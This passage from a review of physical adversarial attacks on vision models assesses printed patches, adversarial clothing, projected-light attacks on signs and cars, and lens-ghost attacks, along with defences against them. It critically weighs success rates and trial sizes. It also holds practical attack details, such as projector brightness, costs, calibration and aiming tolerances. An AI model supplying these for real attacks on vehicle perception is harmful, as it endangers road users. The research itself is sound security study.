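| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
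| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

The most striking result is in the third row, where the real patch, seen close up and from the side, almost never worked, while the pasted one succeeded in 60% of pictures. Many published simulations use some version of that pasting method. The sixth row is odd, since the same steep angle did no harm between 1 and 3 m. The test used only seven objects, so this may reflect which of them the team photographed from that position.

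Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between their model and reality, but that figure comes from comparing two overall averages, 45.96% and 45.26%, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 m, the model overestimates the real success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. They acknowledge this and base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

They then ran the test on 59 single-object scenes and 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, this time including two object detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Patches computed for a single view without expectation over transformation had almost no range. Adding random changes of perspective, rotation, position and size widened the range greatly, but beyond a certain point larger changes brought no consistent gain. Training only on blurred or noisy images had almost no effect. Larger patches worked more often, but they too failed at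 steep angles and unfavourable distances.

In the driving scenes, the patch worked over a wider range of camera positions in one direction than in the other. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so moving the camera one way turns the sign further from view, while moving it the other way turns it back. The two detectors also failed in different places, even on the same approach to the same sign, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector the car uses can't be sure where the patch will work. These detector results come entirely from the reconstructed scenes, because the photographs tested only a classifier. The simulation also leaves out weather, changing light, motion blur and printing flaws.

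### Changing one condition at a time

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) first tested printed patches in a room, then tried to reproduce each result digitally. Their scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. One patch, computed for YOLOv3, was meant to suppress every detection wherever it was placed in the scene. The other, computed for YOLOv5, had to overlap the object it was meant to hide.

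In a digital test, the first patch stopped hiding the tennis racket when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's box. In the room, it still worked when tilted up to 40° away from the camera, but not when rotated more than about 20° in its own plane, even though its training had included rotation. It also needed to be large, and the team used a patch a quarter as wide as the picture for most of their tests.

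The overlapping patch tolerated rotation better. Rotated 30° in its own plane, it still hid the bottle completely and the cup almost completely, but not the person. Tilting it gave less predictable results. A 30° tilt in one direction did not change the results for the bottle or the cup, but raised the detector's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.13 to 0.77, close to the 0.92 measured without a patch.

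The patch's effect rose sharply above a threshold size. A patch 4 cm square left the detector's confidence in the person at 0.68, barely below the normal 0.70, while one 7 cm square cut it to 0.17. The tennis racket needed a patch 11 cm square. The team repeated the test with squares of random noise to make sure that the pattern, and not just the obstruction, was responsible.

Real and digital results differed most when the light changed. The team fixed the camera's exposure and raised the light from 4 to 61 lux, all far dimmer than a normal office. The place-anywhere patch failed once the picture became overexposed, but its digital copy worked at every brightness. The overlapping patch mostly did better in brighter light. The detector's confidence in the person fell from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux, while its confidence in the tennis racket rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.75 at 45 lux. Schack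 and colleagues suggest that glare may play a part but say this needs more testing.

Coloured light had a similar effect. The place-anywhere patch stopped working under a lamp set to hues between 200° and 300°, roughly blue to violet. The overlapping patch did worst under reddish light, below 30° and above 300°. In one comparison, the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was. The detector's mean average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 1, lower when the patch is more successful) was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation.

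The team tested the two patches against different detectors and scored them differently, so the trial can't show which kind is better. It does show that the first can work beside its target only if it is large and nearly upright, and that the second can be small but must be on the target.

### Patterns on people

A person is a harder target than a sign because clothes fold and bodies turn. *AdvReal* (2025) describes patterns computed on a 3D model of a clothed person, with simulated folds and lighting, then printed all over a long-sleeved top and trousers. The outfit has 14 patches, so part of the pattern is visible from most directions and exact placement matters less.

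The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 70.13% against YOLOv12 "in physical scenarios", compared with 21.65% for an earlier method, T-SEA, and 19.70% for another, AdvTexture. But the paper's results list the same three figures for a digital test, in which computer-rendered people stood 1 to 4 m from the camera. The result is still notable because the pattern was computed on a much older model, YOLOv2, and plain white clothing succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

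The success rate also depends on how success is defined. An attack counts as successful if the detector's confidence falls below 0.5 or if its box overlaps the true box around the person by less than 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. By this standard, the pattern succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 99.57% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. When the overlap threshold was lowered to 0.1, the success rate dropped to 6.71%. In the great majority of cases, then, the detector still reported a person and drew a box that overlapped the true one. A car might well brake for such a box, even though it is inaccurate.

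The physical trials used YOLOv5 and 111 photographs of each pattern at 2, 3 and 4 m, or about 37 per distance. The team tested five versions of their pattern, each computed on a different detector. At 4 m in good light, these succeeded in 86% to 97% of photographs, averaging 93.5%, which supports the paper's claim of more than 90% at that distance. T-SEA succeeded in 81% and AdvTexture in 21%. The success rate of the 2019 pattern by Thys and Van Ranst, printed on the same kind of clothing, fell from 81% at 2 m to 27% at 4 m.

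This ranking changed in poor light. Four of the five versions stayed above 90% at 4 m, but the one computed on YOLOv2 dropped from 94% at 3 m to 34% at 4 m, while T-SEA reached 98%. The published results of these trials include no comparison with ordinary clothing, so the detector might have missed some of the people in poor light even without the patterns. In separate videos of people turning on the spot, the patterns worked better from the front and back than from the side, where less of the print is visible.

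Four metres is also very close for a car. Even braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 5 m to stop. Trials at that range are therefore more relevant to a camera over a doorway than to one behind a windscreen.

### How many trials support the 2026 claims

Two papers from April 2026 report better patterns but give much less physical evidence than their titles imply. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriPatch, which simultaneously attacks the detector's confidence score, the position of the box and the removal of duplicate boxes. In digital tests where the attacker knew the detector, TriPatch cut average precision to 6.95% for YOLOv9 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN, counting the results without a patch as 100%.

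For the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30° to either side. Each of the nine positions was tested 20 times. The success rates appear only in a chart, and the text describes them as high from the front and "acceptable" from the sides. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If 18 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The distances are also short. A patch would have to be 2.4 m wide to look as large from 15 m as this one does from 1.5 m.

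Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch called AdvAD on two detectors together so that it would work on others. Averaged over three detectors on a standard set of photographs, it reduced mean average precision to 28.3%, compared with 50.5% for a plain white square and 32.1% for the 2019 patch, an improvement of less than four points in seven years. The software placed every patch at the centre of its target and scaled it to a fixed proportion of the target's size. A person applying a sticker would probably place it less accurately.

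The physical evidence for AdvAD consists of example pictures, indoors and outdoors, of people and vehicles with and without patches. Zhu and colleagues report high success rates in these tests but don't give the rates or the number of trials. They also illustrate their driving simulation with pictures and give no counts. The pictures show that the patch can work after printing, but not how often it fails.

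| Source | Physical tests | Distance | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 520 A4 prints, each photographed at two distances, and several drives | 0.5 and 1.5 m for the prints | Rates for the prints, description of the drives |
| Yuan and Zhang | About 2,100 photographs of seven objects | Under 1 m to over 3 m | Rates, for a classifier only |
| Schack and colleagues | One indoor scene under many conditions | Fixed indoor set-up | Confidence and precision scores |
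| *AdvReal* | 111 photographs per pattern, plus videos | 2 to 4 m | Rates |
| Yan and colleagues | 180 trials | 0.5 to 1.5 m | Rates in a chart |
| Zhu and colleagues | Example pictures, number of trials not given | Not given | No rates |

### What is left of the objection

Lu and colleagues were right that distance matters but wrong that it makes the attacks harmless. Yuan and Zhang computed their patterns for many views, yet their success rate from the front still fell from 61% between 1 and 3 m to 25% beyond 3 m. In *AdvReal*, patterns printed across a whole outfit postponed this decline to at least 4 m. None of the trials in the table measured a success rate at the distance where a car in town has to react. Braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 m, not counting any reaction delay.

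Their argument about majority voting also still has merit. Suppose a system votes over 15 frames (half a second of video at 30 frames per second) and a patch's success in each frame is independent of the others. A patch that works in 25% of frames would fool a majority of the 15 less than 2% of the time, while one that works in 60% would do so 79% of the time. Neighbouring frames in real video look almost the same, so they aren't independent. A patch may therefore fool a long run of frames while the car is in the patch's best range, then fail in every vote once the car leaves that range.

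### Changing screens and stickers on the lens

If one pattern works only from some angles, an attacker can use several. Hoory and colleagues did this in 2020 with flat screens attached to a car that switched patterns according to the camera's position. Hingun and colleagues list that work among the physical tests too small to support statistical conclusions. If each pattern worked at tilts of up to 40° either way, as the place-anywhere patch did indoors, three would cover a half-circle, though different distances might require more.

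Screens bring back an aiming problem that printed patches avoid, because the attacker has to track the camera's position as it moves. Two cameras in different places see the same screen, so a pattern chosen for one may not work on the other. Daylight can also make a screen's image harder to see, whereas paper gets brighter along with its surroundings.

An attacker with access to the camera can put a sticker on its lens instead of having to aim at it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the makers of one such sticker, the translucent patch of 2021, tried it on a Tesla Model X. The sticker is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it adds faint, blurred patches of colour to the image. Because it moves with the camera, it appears in every frame, and the car's speed and vibration don't shift it within the image.

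The target still moves across the picture as the car approaches. With the 1920-pixel camera used in the earlier calculations, a sign 5 m to the side of the car's path appears 277 pixels from the centre of the picture at 30 m and 832 pixels from it at 10 m. A coloured spot in one place would cover the sign for only part of the approach, so the sticker has to affect the whole strip that the sign crosses. If it also spoils the rest of the picture, the driver or the car's software may notice that something is wrong. The attacker also needs time alone with the camera beforehand, and the sticker stays on the lens until somebody cleans it off.

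## Patterns projected onto objects

Projected light only adds to what a surface already reflects, so an attacker can produce fewer colours than with a printer. But a projection can cover the whole object instead of one corner, and the attacker can change it at any moment.

### The colours a projector can reach

Lovisotto and colleagues could turn the white parts of their stop sign bluish but got mostly reds elsewhere. The reason may be that red paint reflects little blue light, while the white lettering reflects both colors. Suppose the paint reflects half of the red light that falls on it and a twentieth of the blue. Full blue from the projector then adds only a tenth as much light to the camera's picture as full red does.

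For their attack, called SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations), Lovisotto and colleagues measured which colours a projector could produce on a sign. They projected 27 colours onto it in turn, using three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the results, leaving ten blank frames between colours so that the camera could readjust. They then trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the sign's colour and the projected one, and they report an error of under 1% per channel. The search for an adversarial pattern uses this network's predictions, so it accounts for the colours the sign can show.

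Filming took less than two minutes, and computing a pattern for YOLOv3 took less than ten. The team measured the colours with a webcam but tested the attack with a phone, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact camera. However, they fitted a separate colour model for each level of ambient light.

The picture must also fit the object's outline. For a flat sign, a single perspective correction is enough.

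### A stop sign in a lecture theatre

The SLAP trials used a real stop sign 0.6 m across and an office projector that cost about $1,500. The projector stood 2 m from the sign and lit it with roughly 800 lux of white light. The team filmed the sign with a phone on a stabilising mount, from 1 to 12 m away and up to 30° to either side. They set the ambient light to five levels from 120 to 600 lux, using the ceiling lights and a floodlight pointed at the sign.

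The team attacked two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, named after the German and American collections of sign photographs used to train them. A classifier needs a cropped image of the sign, so the team marked the sign's position by hand and tracked it through the video with software. The classifier results therefore don't test the step of finding the sign. The table gives the share of frames in which each model missed the stop sign when the attacker had computed the pattern for that model.

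| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% | 69.05% |

Each figure is based on more than 3,400 frames. The paper's transfer results list lower rates for the two classifiers in brighter light, such as 7.2% for Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux, but the paper does not explain the difference. In dim light, the projection was more effective than any of the printed patches over a similar range of distances and angles. One likely reason is that the projection covers the whole sign, so it fills more of the picture at 12 m than a small patch would.

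The attack's success fell sharply as the light increased. At 440 lux, slightly dimmer than an office, it failed almost completely against Mask R-CNN and in half the frames against YOLOv3. Lisa-CNN was much easier to fool than the others, but it also missed the unaltered sign in a few places.

Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign from its eight-sided outline alone, or even from a faint reflection in a window. Light projected onto the face of a sign can't change its outline, which may explain why this model resisted the attack better. Mask R-CNN was also slower, taking up to 300 milliseconds to process a frame, compared with 22 for YOLOv3. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m in 300 milliseconds.

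### Patterns computed for the wrong model

Lovisotto and colleagues tested how well their patterns transfer to other models by running every video through every model and through Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose workings they couldn't inspect.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 pattern against Mask R-CNN | Mask R-CNN pattern against YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 pattern against Google Vision | Mask R-CNN pattern against Google Vision |
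|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 73.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 4.0% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| 300 lux | 3.6% | 32.0% | 72.3% | 65.9% |
| 440 lux | 0.8% | 5.4% | 35.3% | 33.6% |
| 600 lux | 0.2% | 0.1% | 23.7% | 16.7% |

The pattern computed on YOLOv3 usually hid the sign from Mask R-CNN at 120 lux but almost never did at 180 lux. Patterns computed on the more robust model worked better on other models, but they too had mostly stopped working by 440 lux.

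In the Google test, the team submitted one frame per second and excluded frames taken from beyond 6 m, because the service missed most unaltered signs at that distance. They published no miss rate for the unaltered sign at closer range, so the projection may not have caused all of the reported misses.

The same doubt applies to Gtsrb-CNN in brighter light. At 440 lux, it missed the sign in 43.7% of frames under the pattern computed for it, 40.3% under the one for YOLOv3 and 41.1% under the one for Mask R-CNN. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 7.2% of frames under its own pattern and 32.5% under the YOLOv3 pattern. Most of those misses can't depend on the details of the computed pattern. Glare from the floodlight may have contributed, or perhaps any strong coloured light makes this model miss the sign.

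### The road test and the range of the projector

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried the attack outdoors, on a private road shortly before sunset. They mounted the sign 2 m high, put the projector about 2 m in front of it, and drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h with a phone filming from inside the car. At 120 lux of ambient light, the two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77% of frames. They measured from 18 m away to about 7 m, where the sign left the phone's view because its angle was fixed.

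The team reused the patterns they had computed indoors for 120 lux, which suggests that an attacker could prepare a set in advance and pick one to suit the light. The car's low beams made no noticeable difference, though the team expects high beams to weaken the attack. They also drove at 190, 280 and 450 lux but published those results only as charts.

At that speed, the car takes 2.6 to 4 seconds to cover the 11 m. A camera running at 30 frames per second would record about 80 to 120 frames in that time, and a detector that found the sign in 23% of them would detect it 18 to 27 times. That might well be enough for an object tracker to register the sign, as happened in the simulated driving system of Wang and colleagues. The road test did not include a tracker or automatic braking.

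The experiment also provides little evidence about aiming in use. The projector was stationary and close to a fixed sign, and the team had aligned it beforehand. Nobody had to set it up quickly, hide it or keep it on target while it moved. A projector 2 m in front of a stop sign is also in plain view of traffic.

Moving the projector farther away requires a brighter, more expensive model. A 5,000-lumen projector costing $3,200 would work from 7.5 m, while the 12,000-lumen projector, with a range of 13 m, costs $44,379. These ranges come from the illuminance formula, not from trials, and apply only when the ambient light is near 120 lux. Aiming also gets harder with distance. From 7.5 m, a pointing error of 0.18° shifts the pattern by one cell.

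### Calibrating for other surfaces

Most objects have more than the two main colours of a stop sign, so in their Optical Adversarial Attack (OPAD), Gnanasambandam and colleagues measured how each point on an object responded to projected light. After every step of the search for a pattern, they replaced any colour the projector couldn't produce at a given point with one it could. This lets the attacker compute the whole pattern beforehand and project it only once.

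With this calibration, the team made a classifier mistake a book for 10 of the 15 other things they tried. The simpler method from the 2020 feasibility study on face recognition, which corrects colour across the whole picture at once, succeeded for only 3.

Calibration can't compensate for an unsuitable surface, though. In a larger test on four objects, OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. It succeeded in all 16 attempts on a cardigan and 8 of 16 on a basketball, but only 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. Success depended much more on the object than on the classifier, and the team attributes this to the optical properties of the surfaces.

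OPAD's projection made a classifier label a metal stop sign as a speed limit sign, even after the camera moved 30° to the side. The attack failed when the camera zoomed out too far. It also failed at the highest of five sensitivity settings, where many pixels were at maximum brightness and couldn't record the pattern. These were single demonstrations, so they don't establish exactly where the limits lie. All of OPAD's targets were classifiers, not detectors.

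### Curved surfaces

A flat picture bends when projected onto a car body. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) corrected for this by projecting a checkerboard onto a car and marking by hand where its corners fell. They used those points to compute a smooth warp (a thin-plate spline) that predicts where the rest of the picture will land. They added a colour model like SLAP's and searched for a pattern that would hide the car from the detector.

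The car was a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled model. A 3,000-lumen projector stood 1.5 to 2.5 m from it indoors, and a phone on a motorised slider filmed from up to 20° to either side. The abstract reports success of "up to 100%", which the attack reached against YOLOv3 at 100 lux, from 1.5 to 2 m away and within 7.5° of straight on. The average success rates over all angles at 1.5 m are much lower. The table shows how often each detector failed to report a car.

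| Ambient light | YOLOv3, attacked | YOLOv3, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attacked | Mask R-CNN, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% | 0% | 18% | 25% |

Against Mask R-CNN, the projection raised the rate of missed detections by 20 percentage points in the dimmest setting and by 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, the detector missed the car less often with the projection than without it. Any frame without the label "car" counts as a successful attack, so labelling the car a "truck" would count too, although a vehicle should brake for either.

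Zhou and colleagues say that their setup simulates an attack from 15 to 25 m on a real car. It reproduces the geometry of such an attack but not the amount of light needed. A full-sized car has a hundred times the surface area of the model, so lighting the same share of it equally brightly takes a hundred times as much light. With the same lens at ten times the distance, that would require a 300,000-lumen projector. A narrower lens would reduce this figure, because much of the original beam missed the model, but the gap is too large to ignore.

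They also acknowledge that the attack works only on objects that are stationary or moving slowly relative to the projector. Their warp is specific to one car and one projector position, and an attacker would have to collect the data for it beforehand from the target or an identical object. They suggest parked cars and traffic cones as the most likely targets. They propose projecting from one moving vehicle onto another, but didn't test it.

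### Learning the pattern on the object itself

The methods described so far all depend on predicting what the camera will record. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used photographs of the real scene instead. Their method, PAPLA, projects a pattern onto the object, photographs the result, runs the detector on the photograph, adjusts the pattern and projects it again. The photographs capture the effects of the surface, the light and the projector's faults, so the search accounts for them automatically.

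In the laboratory, they used this loop against YOLOv3 with a 6,000-lumen projector, 100 lux of ambient light and small objects up to 1.5 m from the camera. The detector's confidence fell to 0 for a stop sign, a cup and a potted plant, and to 0.04 for a model car. Printed patches computed in the ordinary way left it at 0.96 or higher. The comparison favors projection, because they tuned each pattern to one fixed camera and then tested it from the same place. With another detector, Faster R-CNN, confidence for the cup was 0 when they scored a single lens, but 0.74 when they took the higher score from the same camera's two lenses. A pattern tuned to one viewpoint may therefore fail a short distance to the side.

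The team then tested the model car in 81 runs, one for each combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. The median cut in confidence was 45% from straight on, but only 6% and 11% from 20° to either side. Distance had the largest effect, with a median cut of under 1% at 0.5 m, 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m. However, the detector didn't find the model car beyond 1.5 m even without a pattern, so the attack worked best near the limit of the detector's range.

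Ambient light had no statistically significant effect between 100 and 400 lux, which seems to contradict the SLAP results. But each combination was run only once and results differed greatly between distances, so a moderate effect of light would be hard to detect. Raising the projector's output from 1,800 to 6,000 lumens increased the median result from 7% to 30%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

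The loop's effect depended on surface colour. On otherwise identical cups, it removed all of Faster R-CNN's confidence when the cup was white, light grey or yellow, but reduced it by 78% on a green cup, 46% on an orange one and 45% on a blue one.

In outdoor tests against YOLOv4, PAPLA cut the detection confidence for a real parked car from 0.95 to 0 and for a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. Earlier studies used detection thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, and the stop sign would have counted as hidden only at 0.4. Confidence fluctuated during the search because the outdoor scene kept changing.

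Biton and colleagues say that the method can't follow a moving object or work on a hollow one, such as a bicycle, which has no surface to project onto. It also needs a clear line of sight throughout the search. The attacker's camera has to be roughly where the victim's will be, which is feasible against a fixed security camera. But an approaching car passes through many positions, and the attacker can occupy only a few of them.

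### What researchers have tested since

YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN were already several years old when most of these trials took place, and their exact failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. The limits on colour and brightness come from the projector and the surface, so they also apply to newer models. The evidence on whether newer models are easier or harder to fool is patchy.

Biton and colleagues showed some of their projected patterns to YOLOv11, a much later detector, without recomputing them for it. Its confidence fell by 100% for the potted plant and the cup, but by only about a third for the stop sign. YOLOv11 didn't detect the model car even without a pattern.

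*VIPA* (November 2026) has the newest results, though only for classifiers. Its three targets included ViT and ConvNeXt V2, which are more recent than the models in SLAP. One pattern per scene, used against all three, caused a wrong answer in 74.9% of trials and a chosen wrong answer in 32.0%. The camera stood at positions not used in the search for the pattern. In the one scene for which the paper lists distances, it was 0.63 to 0.75 m away. *CAPAA* (2025), which also attacks several classifiers at once and was designed to withstand changes of camera position, reached 56.9% and 18.8% in *VIPA*'s tests.

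These rates depend as much on the objects as on the method. On three other scenes, *VIPA* caused a wrong answer in 90.9% of trials instead of 74.9%. It fails on dark surfaces, which absorb the light, and on intricate ones such as a leafy plant. Preparing an attack takes 45 minutes to an hour for each scene. The object must stay still throughout, because even a slight movement can spoil the alignment and often forces the team to start again.

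Some recent work uses a projector only as a substitute for paint. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes computed camouflage for cars, tested by projecting it onto 3D-printed models in near darkness. The attack worked on every sample, but there were few of them, and the near darkness gave the projection its best possible contrast. A detection also counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half, so the attack would be scored as a success even if the detector found the car but drew the box inaccurately.

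Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, have been studied less. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that most earlier light attacks targeted older convolutional networks, often ones that read traffic signs, and proposes a test for the newer models. None of these later studies measures one attack on a full-sized sign across a range of distances, angles and light levels, as SLAP did.

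### Whether anyone would notice

Researchers often call projected attacks stealthy, but they use the word in different senses. Lovisotto and colleagues use it partly to mean that the attack leaves no trace afterwards. They also showed that their patterns evade SentiNet, a program that detects the small, unusually influential areas that printed patches create. Because a projection spreads over the whole sign, SentiNet missed it in 93% to 100% of the frames tested.

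Neither property hides the light during the attack. In the SLAP trials, the projector could light the sign nearly seven times as brightly as the dimmest ambient setting did. A passer-by would see a brightly lit, oddly coloured sign and could follow the beam back to its source. Biton and colleagues concede that their projections are more conspicuous than printed patches and may arouse suspicion.

*VIPA* seems to offer a way round this, since its patterns cause colour changes in the camera's picture that are hard to see. But the paper measures these changes against the same object under plain grey light from the same projector, whereas someone in the street would compare it with an object that has no projector pointed at it. OPAD uses a similar baseline of uniform light, and even so Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot go unnoticed. The pattern has to be strong enough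 to survive losses in the projector, the surface and the camera, so on difficult surfaces the attacker has to make it more visible. Infrared light avoids this problem, but only some cameras detect it.

### Defences

Lovisotto and colleagues tested adversarial training by retraining both sign classifiers with images altered by a simple digital attack, then running them on the videos already recorded. For Gtsrb-CNN, the attack's success rate fell from 99.96% to 20.23% at 120 lux and from 90.53% to 23.57% at 180 lux. The drop was smaller at 300 lux, from 56.51% to 48.18%. For Lisa-CNN, the success rate fell below 1% at every light level. Retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary signs by about 0.4 percentage points.

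Results in the paper's appendix weaken the case that adversarial training is a strong defence. The team also retrained both classifiers from scratch without any altered images, and these missed the sign in 0.0% of frames under every projection and at every light level. Retraining alone therefore protected the models at least as well as adversarial training did. Most likely, the patterns suited the particular copies they were computed for and didn't transfer to new ones. The team didn't recompute the patterns for the retrained models, so the trial can't show how well models retrained with or without adversarial training would resist an attacker who had access to them.

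*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested adversarial training against fluorescent patches on traffic signs and found that it did not notably reduce the attack's success. After the training, one classifier reached 51% accuracy and all the others stayed below 40%.

In the SLAP trials, randomly resizing and padding the picture before classification raised Gtsrb-CNN's miss rate at 600 lux from 12.79% to 51.37%. The attacker had computed the pattern to survive such changes, but the classifier handled them poorly.

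Repairing the image may work better. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes SafeSign, a system that combines several views of a sign to reconstruct the parts that projected light has altered. It raised the accuracy of three sign-recognition models by an average of 54.8%. SafeSign was trained on generated examples of altered signs, so its value depends on how closely those examples resemble what an attacker would project.

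A vehicle can also check the camera's detections against a detailed map. *The Fluorescent Veil* recommends this because traffic signs rarely move and changing one usually requires official approval, so a map can record a stop sign that the camera has missed. The map would not help detect a parked car or a traffic cone, the targets that Zhou and colleagues considered.

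## Light aimed into the camera lens

Projecting light into the camera lens wastes less of it than projecting onto a sign, which scatters most of the light away from the camera. A projection onto a sign also has to outshine the daylight there. Aiming at the lens leaves the sign unchanged, so people outside the narrow beam may see nothing unusual, but the attacker has to hit a much smaller target and control where the light lands inside the camera.

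### Why a projector can't simply overlay its picture

A projector would have to stand in front of the sign to overlay an image on it directly, because where light lands on the camera's sensor depends on the direction it comes from. Man and colleagues proved in GhostImage that adding another lens doesn't help. The lens enlarges or shrinks everything behind it by the same factor, so a projector beside the sign still appears beside it.

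An angled sheet of glass in front of the camera can overlay an image on the sign. The glass lets light from the sign through and reflects light from a screen off to the side, so both reach the lens from the same direction. Man and colleagues tested this in their laboratory with ordinary glass and got their chosen wrong answer in 55% of cases. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes the same method against face recognition, using a tablet lying on a table, with the camera and the picture of a face less than a metre apart. The glass doesn't need an exact angle, but it has to stand close to the camera, so the method can't be used against a passing car.

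### Where a ghost falls

Ghosts need no glass. Man and colleagues worked out where they fall by moving a torch around in front of a camera. The fixed ratio of distances that they found gives the ghost's position as

$$G = O - \frac{A - O}{r}$$

where *A* is the position of the light source in the picture, *O* is the centre of the picture, *G* is the position of the ghost, and *r* is the distance from *A* to *O* divided by the distance from *O* to *G*. A lens produces several ghosts, each with its own fixed *r*. If *r* is 2, a light 400 pixels to the left of the centre makes a ghost 200 pixels to the right. A negative *r* puts the ghost on the same side as the light. The light can even be outside the picture while its ghost is inside it.

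The formula also shows how far a ghost ends up from its target when a bump tilts the camera. If *r* is 1, the one-degree tilt that moves the sign by 29 pixels moves the ghost 29 pixels in the opposite direction, leaving them 58 pixels apart. At 30 m, where the sign is 33 pixels wide, the ghost would miss it completely. Man and colleagues say the ghost must cover the object almost entirely for the attack to work.

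The attack also relies on automatic exposure to make the ghost stand out. In Man and colleagues' measurements, adding light from the projector darkened the rest of the picture by a factor of

$$\gamma = \frac{I_{env}}{I + I_{env}}$$

where *I* is the projector's illuminance at the lens and *I*<sub>env</sub> is the ambient illuminance, both in lux. In a room at 300 lux, a projector that adds 400 lux dims the sign to 43% of its normal brightness. The camera dims the ghost by the same factor, but the ghost also gains light from the projector.

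### How much detail a ghost can carry

An ordinary lamp makes a ghost of a single colour. A projector can put a pattern in the ghost, but only a tiny part of the projected picture enters it. The number of projector pixels in the ghost is

$$P_f = \frac{P_O\,S_f}{\dfrac{h}{w}\left(\dfrac{d}{r_{throw}}\right)^{2}}$$

where *P*<sub>O</sub> is the number of pixels in the whole projected picture, *S*<sub>f</sub> is the area at the camera from which light enters the ghost, *h* and *w* are the height and width of the projected picture, *d* is the distance from projector to camera, and *r*<sub>throw</sub> is the throw ratio. The bottom of the fraction is the area of the projected picture when it reaches the camera.

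Man and colleagues' projector had 1024 by 768 pixels, and their camera had a capture area *S*<sub>f</sub> of 0.0156 square centimetres. The longest lens made for the projector has a throw ratio of 7.2. At 1 m, it projects a picture 13.9 cm wide and 10.4 cm high, an area of about 145 square centimetres. The ghost therefore receives about 85 pixels, or roughly 9 by 9. At 3 m the picture has nine times the area, so the ghost receives about 3 by 3 pixels.

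The team instead fitted an $80 camera zoom lens to the projector, which raised the throw ratio to 20. With this lens, the formula gives a ghost of about 26 by 26 pixels at 1 m and 5 by 5 at 5 m. Beyond about 26 m, the ghost would contain less than one pixel and could show only a single colour. A longer lens would extend this distance but make aiming harder.

### Two tolerances

It is fairly easy for an attacker to aim a projector well enough just to light the lens. At a throw ratio of 20, the projected picture is a twentieth as wide as its distance from the projector, so the aim can be off by 1.4° to either side before the light misses the lens. At a ratio of 7.2, it can be off by 4°. These angles are the same at any distance because the picture widens in proportion to distance.

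Sending the intended part of the picture into the ghost is much harder. If the capture area were a square, it would be 1.25 mm across. By the pointing formula given earlier, an error of about 0.07° at 1 m, or 0.007° at 10 m, moves the picture by that much, so the camera receives a neighbouring part of it instead of the intended pattern. These figures are calculated, and no one has published measurements of them. By comparison, an error of 0.11° moves a projected pattern by one cell on a sign 13 m away.

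A wobble of 0.1° would move the picture by 17 mm at 10 m, or about fourteen times the width of the capture area. A tripod on firm ground can hold a projector steady enough for a fixed camera, but a moving car adds vibration.

The attacker can avoid the stricter tolerance by projecting a single colour, since every part of the picture is then the same, but this gives less control over the result. Man and colleagues simulated the attack on a classifier with 1,000 possible answers. A single colour caused a wrong answer in 50% of cases, a pattern of 2 by 2 blocks in 80%, and patterns of 3 by 3 or more in every case. Reliably causing a particular wrong answer took about 15 by 15 blocks. At a throw ratio of 20, the formula allows that much detail only within 1.7 m.

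### What GhostImage achieved

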